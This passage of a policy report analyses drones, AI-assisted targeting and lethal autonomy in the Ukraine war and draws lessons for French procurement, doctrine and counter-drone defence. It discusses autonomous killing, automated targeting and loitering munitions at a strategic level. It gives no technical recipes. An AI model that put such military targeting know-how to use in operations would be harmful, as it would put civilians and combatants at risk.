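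Tourret regards Delta as the most developed example of this trend, because it automates targeting and works with more specialised applications. Russia is trying to copy it with Lis Prometey, a system from the arms maker Kalashnikov. In 2020 Fouillet and Lassalle expected similar software to link French front-line units to their artillery. They warned that jamming could paralyse a headquarters that depended on the software. They also thought that senior commanders who could see every platoon on a screen would be tempted to interfere with what each one was doing.

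A person may formally approve each target and still have little control, because faster software leaves less time to notice when the information is wrong. In *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs Ifri's centre on the geopolitics of technology, recalls that operators of Israel's Lavender targeting program had only a few tens of seconds to approve a target. In the American-Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, forces using the Maven Smart System struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours. On the first day, bombs hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, and no AI program had flagged the problem.

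### Autonomous killing and the robot-only battle

In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues concluded that AI in Ukraine mainly speeds up the work of human operators, who keep control over lethal decisions. But on 10 June 2026, according to a *New Scientist* report cited by de Roucy-Rochegonde, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy revealed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

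The two accounts can mostly be reconciled, because Kostiuk and colleagues describe what most units do, while Kokhanovskyy described a test. But their statement about human control was too broad, since the killings he disclosed took place well before they published. His disclosure also shows that autonomous killing was already technically possible, so it must have stayed rare for other reasons, probably some mix of reliability, cost, caution and the availability of pilots and cables.

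How far the machines acted alone in that test depends on what "fully autonomous" meant. Kostiuk and colleagues complain that people in Ukraine use the word "autonomous" for any platform with basic autonomous functions. An officer still makes a large decision if he checks that only enemy soldiers are in a small area before a drone attacks whatever moves there, but that decision passes to the drone if it roams a town and identifies soldiers itself.

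De Roucy-Rochegonde presents the two events together, but the robot-only battle is of a different kind. On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that the Ukrainian army had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones, "for the first time in history". The absence of soldiers does not show who steered the machines or decided when they fired. Kostiuk and colleagues found that most Ukrainian ground robots still worked under manual or semi-autonomous control, usually within line of sight, and needed constant maintenance at the front. Remote operators probably controlled much of the April attack too. The attack is important because it spared the infantry the most dangerous part of an assault, but it is weak evidence that machines made the decisions.

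### The forecasts against the war

The FRS researchers were right about the order of events. Intelligence processing came early, as Mazzuchi and colleagues expected, and robots now carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, as Fouillet and Lassalle foresaw. Cheap machines have helped bring back attrition. People still run most of the drones, and each team handles three to eight, well short of the 6 to 20 per operator that Fouillet and Lassalle envisaged for the period to 2035.

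Their predictions about small drones were less accurate. Fouillet and Lassalle thought the smallest ones would be hard to destroy because they are fast and difficult to detect, but both armies in Ukraine lose theirs within days. Mazzuchi and colleagues thought cost would confine AI-guided munitions to special forces, but Ukrainian firms now put simple guidance on disposable drones. None of them anticipated drones controlled by fibre-optic cable.

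The researchers made these mistakes because they looked mostly at great powers and their long procurement plans, while much of the change in Ukraine came from civilian parts and small firms. Mazzuchi and colleagues came closest to anticipating this when they warned that armed groups could combine commercial robots with free machine-learning software to gain a local advantage, much as the large Russian and Ukrainian armies have since done.

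The 2040 date for swarms could still prove about right, or much too late. The test near Bakhmut doesn't refute it, since killing with an autonomous weapon is a much smaller step than running whole missions with coordinated swarms. But the test does show the danger of planning as if no lethal autonomous weapons would appear before 2040. Fouillet and Lassalle noted that a breakthrough in AI could bring their dates forward.

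Announcements of first uses can't show that autonomy has become routine. Units could provide better evidence by counting the strikes in which software chose the target after launch. Ukraine already rewards its units for their results, so its army could record whether a person or software chose each target. If autonomy were spreading, the number of strikes per pilot should rise sharply, and Russia should need fewer recruits for its drone forces. Large orders for drones with target recognition, combined with falling orders for fibre-optic ones, would be another sign. So would regular finds of target-recognition software in wreckage, or standing orders that keep friendly troops out of areas where drones find and attack targets on their own.

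## What the findings mean for French forces

French planners can spend additional money for drones in three ways. They can buy cheap drones in bulk now, buy weapons that strike far behind the front, or first build the networks, training and industry that make any drone useful. Drones bought in bulk too early go out of date in storage, but if planners wait, regiments may go to war without ever having trained with or against drones.

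### Stocks that age and units that don't learn

In Ukraine, about six weeks now pass between a battlefield innovation and the enemy's response, according to an estimate from France's joint military staff cited in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), a report for the Senate's defence committee. A drone stored for a year would miss eight or nine such rounds. Its motors would still work, but its radio might use a band that the enemy had already learned to jam. Cédric Perrin, the committee's chair, suggested storing components that age slowly instead of finished drones.

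French programmes for larger drones have already run years late. The Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone that France is developing with Germany, Italy and Spain, dates from 2016. In autumn 2025 the head of the French air force told senators that it was already outdated and might reach him five years late. The army chose the smaller Patroller in 2016 and expected deliveries from 2018. It received the first one in February 2024, and in April 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, announced the end of the programme.

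Even a fast French programme is slow by Ukrainian standards. In May 2022 the defence innovation agency asked industry for a loitering munition that could destroy a light armoured vehicle within 5 kilometres, stay airborne for half an hour, strike within about a metre of its target and cost less than €20,000. It had chosen two projects by September. The resulting weapon, Damocles, reached the forces at the end of 2025, some thirty of those six-week rounds later.

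Waiting to buy drones would still be risky. Olivier Dujardin and Lauraline Maniglier, who wrote a book on drones and defence against them, told the senators that the forces had too few trained people and that many units were still unused to drones in large numbers. The joint staff said the army had enough operators. Both may be right, if the staff meant enough for the few thousand drones that France owns. The army wrote its first exploratory paper on using loitering munitions only in 2024. Realistic training also destroys drones, so a unit that can't risk crashing any will learn little. France therefore needs to buy some now and use them up in training rather than store them.

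### Tourret's priorities

Tourret ends his 2025 paper by advising Europeans, and mostly France, not to rush. As "second movers", they can adopt what worked in Ukraine without repeating the failures or disorganising their own forces. This is a real advantage for designs and software, but it helps less with skills, which each army has to learn for itself.

He would put the main effort into a single information and decision-support system, similar to Ukraine's Delta. The French army, navy and air force have each modernised their own networks, but he thinks these separate networks don't work together well enough. For example, an army drone may spot a radar that only an aircraft can reach, and the radar's position then has to pass from one network to another before the radar moves. A common digital language would also let the forces replace their drones often while keeping the network, which makes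 the network the better long-term purchase. But jamming could paralyse a headquarters that depended on it, as Fouillet and Lassalle warned.

Tourret next calls for a "drone culture". He wants regiments to experiment and soldiers to get used to modifying their own equipment, with help from reservists who bring civilian skills. He proposes competitions for pilots, programmers and model-makers, and would open the state's drone partnership with industry to some civilian and sports associations. His precedent is France's "popular aviation" movement, in which flying clubs worked with the authorities. Such a scheme would also help the state monitor technology that is easy to turn into a weapon. At this stage he does not prioritise mass production or "perfect" drones.

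The exception is long-range strike, his short-term priority for purchases. He wants loitering munitions that fly 50 to 200 kilometres, to suppress enemy air defences and hit forces and supplies before they reach the front. An attacker normally has to choose between many weapons that overwhelm a defence and a few sophisticated ones that get through it, but he thinks drones can do both. They would also help French aircraft make better use of their missiles against an enemy who expects France to run out of them. He suggests a dedicated force to manage these strikes together with conventional weapons, and cites a 2022 FRS report by Gros and colleagues for the American model.

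Gros's 2024 testimony supports this priority, since he expected a decisive advantage for whichever side could find and hit many movable targets deep behind the front. The army would have to find those targets and also track them while the munition is in flight, because a munition may need an hour to fly 150 kilometres and a command post can leave in that time. The Patroller was supposed to provide this reconnaissance, and its cancellation left a gap that the senators list first among France's shortages. If France buys the munitions before it fills that gap, their range will exceed the distance at which the army can locate and track targets.

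These recommendations are Tourret's, not the foundation's. Gros's testimony dealt mainly with Russian and Ukrainian stocks. Industry could not replace heavy weapons as fast as the war destroyed them, and the inference for France is that it should not count on doing so either. The FRS studies that deal directly with the French army were written before the invasion. Fouillet and Lassalle rated jamming as the army's best defence against massed machines, but that judgement needs revising now that some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio.

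### The Senate's robotic army

Le Gleut and two fellow senators conclude that France "is not ready for the war of robots". It owns a few thousand drones, while Ukraine uses up to 15,000 a day. At the end of 2024, French forces had 31 counter-drone systems and 150 jamming rifles. The senators worry less about technology than about doctrine and organisation, because the ministry runs drones, counter-drone defence, AI and command systems as separate efforts with separate budgets. They heard from Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, but from no FRS researcher.

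They first recommend making drones, robots and AI the backbone of France's conventional forces, as a form of "robotic deterrence". They also want a programme of at least €1 billion, modelled on Britain's Asgard project, to connect sensors, command software, satellites and robots. Other proposals include new test centres, faster purchasing and a specialised reserve of civilian pilots, engineers and programmers.

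Part of the urgency comes from the budget. The military spending law for 2024–2030 originally allocated €5 billion to drones, or 1.25% of the total, and a 2026 revision raised this to €8.4 billion, or 1.92%. About 90% of the original sum was for a few large programmes, including the Eurodrone, a stealthy combat drone and naval mine clearance. That left roughly €500 million over seven years for everything else, which is more worrying than the overall share.

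The senators compare drones' share of defence spending with an estimate that drones cause 80% of Russian losses. The comparison is a poor guide to what France should spend on them, because a defence budget also pays for salaries, submarines and nuclear weapons, and because Ukraine's shortage of shells has raised the share of losses that drones cause.

They also criticise the ministry for having spent only 28% of its drone money, but even that figure is too high, because more than half of the €1.42 billion they count is money that parliament had only budgeted for 2026. Payments in 2024 and 2025, the first two years of the seven-year plan, came to €675 million, about 12% of the €5.5 billion then planned. The 2026 budget allows €1.53 billion in new commitments, four times the 2025 figure, so the pace may be changing.

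Tourret and the senators both want a shared network, more experiments in the regiments, reservists, and weapons that reach far behind the front. The senators go further on numbers. Ronan Le Gleut told the committee that France needed some tens of thousands of drones, enough to train with and to survive the first shock of a major war, but Perrin saw no point in filling regiments with drones that would soon be out of date. The senators also go further on the shape of the forces, but none of their seventeen recommendations names a programme to cut. Until somebody decides what to cut, a backbone that receives 2% of the money will exist mostly in name.

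Their compromise on stocks is to pay manufacturers to keep production lines ready, much as electricity markets pay power stations to stand by. The state would fix specifications, volumes and deadlines by contract and could start production at any time. The head of the defence procurement agency (DGA), Patrick Pailloux, gave a similar reason for Chorus, a long-range munition that the carmaker Renault is developing with the aircraft firm Turgis & Gaillard. France aims for a range of 3,000 kilometres and a price of €100,000. Pailloux does not plan to buy many, because they will soon be obsolete, but wants to know that Renault could mass-produce them. The senators note that no contract yet guarantees that such lines will stay open. A reserved line can't replace the drones an army loses before the factory delivers, or let anyone practise with drones in peacetime.

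### What France has ordered and tried

In June 2024 the DGA and the land-defence industry association Gicat launched a "drone pact", which brings manufacturers and soldiers together early and aims for quick contracts. It now has more than 180 members, according to Daily Euronaval's *Et maintenant, un pacte « Drones navals de Défense »* (2026). One member, the start-up Harmattan AI, delivered 1,000 small drones within months, at under €1,000 each, so that the forces could prepare for Orion 2026, a large exercise. The ministry ordered 5,000 more in June 2026, for delivery in early 2027.

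Le Gleut and colleagues expected French forces to receive about 10,000 drones in 2026, nearly half of them loitering munitions. Ukraine uses more drones than that in a day, but France is not at war and doesn't need to match it. The firm order for Damocles covers only 460 munitions, so most of the loitering munitions would have to come from other contracts. Production capacity is growing faster than orders. Guillaume and Loeve (2026) reported in *Renault teams up with Thales to boost France’s drone production* that Renault will build another loitering munition, Thales's Toutatis, at an estimated 1,000 a month.

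The army and the ministry's AI agency are also preparing Pendragon, an experimental combat unit of about twenty ground robots and drones meant to cooperate autonomously. They hope to have it ready in 2027, but the ministry has not decided what happens after that. Manufacturers have trouble testing in France. The site at Brétigny-sur-Orge restricts jamming and doesn't allow one drone to ram another, so some firms test abroad and risk exposing what they have learned.

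It is unclear how far France still relies on Chinese drone technology. Perrin told the committee that the gendarmerie's only equipment for protecting festivals and sports events came from the Chinese company DJI, and that it could detect and jam only DJI drones. An attacker can avoid it by using another brand. Perrin had also heard that the forces no longer held any DJI equipment, but he didn't know whether anyone had checked. Both statements can be true only if "the forces" excludes the gendarmerie, a military body that does police work for the interior ministry.

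The original spending law gave counter-drone defence about €350 million, or under 0.1% of the total, which was even less than it gave drones. On 25 November 2026 the government and industry presented a counter-drone pact that extends the drone pact and runs to the end of summer 2027. At the launch, the junior armed forces minister, Alice Rufo, called the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East a "quite brutal reality check" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France kicks off defense-industry pact to build up counter-drone efforts*). She said France had already had problems because it lacked such defences, but gave no details.

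That month the forces also received their first French-made interceptor drones, two months after ordering them, according to *La France reçoit ses premiers drones chasseurs de drones* (Boero, 2026). Harmattan AI's Gobi Zephyr flies at 350 kilometres an hour and rams its target instead of using explosives. The speed of delivery is impressive, since the government's first draft of the 2026 revision did not mention interceptors and the Senate had to add them. But the innovation agency already wants interceptors that can stop drones flying faster than 400 kilometres an hour, which the Gobi Zephyr is too slow to chase.

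### How much autonomy France allows

France still renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA) and permits lethal weapons with some autonomy (SALIA). Le Gleut and colleagues would keep this distinction but interpret the second category broadly. They want to allow any research for defensive purposes and avoid new rules that would slow France down, especially in counter-drone work. The ministry's ethics committee had already written in January 2025 that saturation attacks would probably force armies to automate more.

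The senators describe a shift from a human "in the loop", who approves each strike, to one "on the loop", who sets the targets and limits beforehand, supervises the weapon and can stop it. But a drone needs autonomy most when jamming has cut its link, and then nobody can call it back. Control then depends on the limits of time, place and target that a commander set before launch, so those limits determine how strict French policy is in practice.

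The senators cite "fire and forget" missiles, which follow their target without further help, as evidence that SALIA already exist. Perrin objected that such a missile has its target from the start, whereas a loitering munition can choose one later. He was right, because the argument over autonomous weapons is about the choice of target.

The senators' argument is stronger for machines that fight other machines. An interceptor that picks out an incoming drone by itself kills nobody if it works properly, and a human may be too slow to approve each shot in a large attack. But this reasoning doesn't apply to strikes on the ground, because infantry hide in even the emptiest part of the Ukrainian front.

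### Would France fight this kind of war?

Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked shells, and neither side controls the air. France has a modern air force, nuclear weapons and allies. With air support, a French brigade might need far fewer FPV drones, and France's nuclear weapons should deter any enemy from threatening its survival. France might therefore be preparing for conditions its own forces would not face.

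In an earlier Senate report, *Ukraine : un an de guerre*, Perrin and Todeschini (2023) argued that nuclear deterrence doesn't cover every case and must not become a new Maginot Line, a reference to the border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. France also wants to be able to fight beside its allies in a major conventional war. For such a war, Perrin and Todeschini recommended strike and observation drones for every ground unit, and mobile defences against enemy drones.

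Air power is a better reason for France not to copy Ukraine's huge fleet of FPV drones, although the number of French combat aircraft fell from 686 in 1991 to 254 in 2021. These aircraft would also have to break through an enemy's air defences before they could protect anyone. Tourret wants cheap long-range munitions for that job, so relying on air power strengthens the case for long-range strike.

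French forces still need counter-drone defence, because the enemy decides what it will fly. In the Red Sea since 2023, attackers with modest means have made much better-equipped forces spend heavily to stop cheap drones. Drones are also a problem in peacetime, and have already flown over Île Longue, the base of France's nuclear missile submarines.
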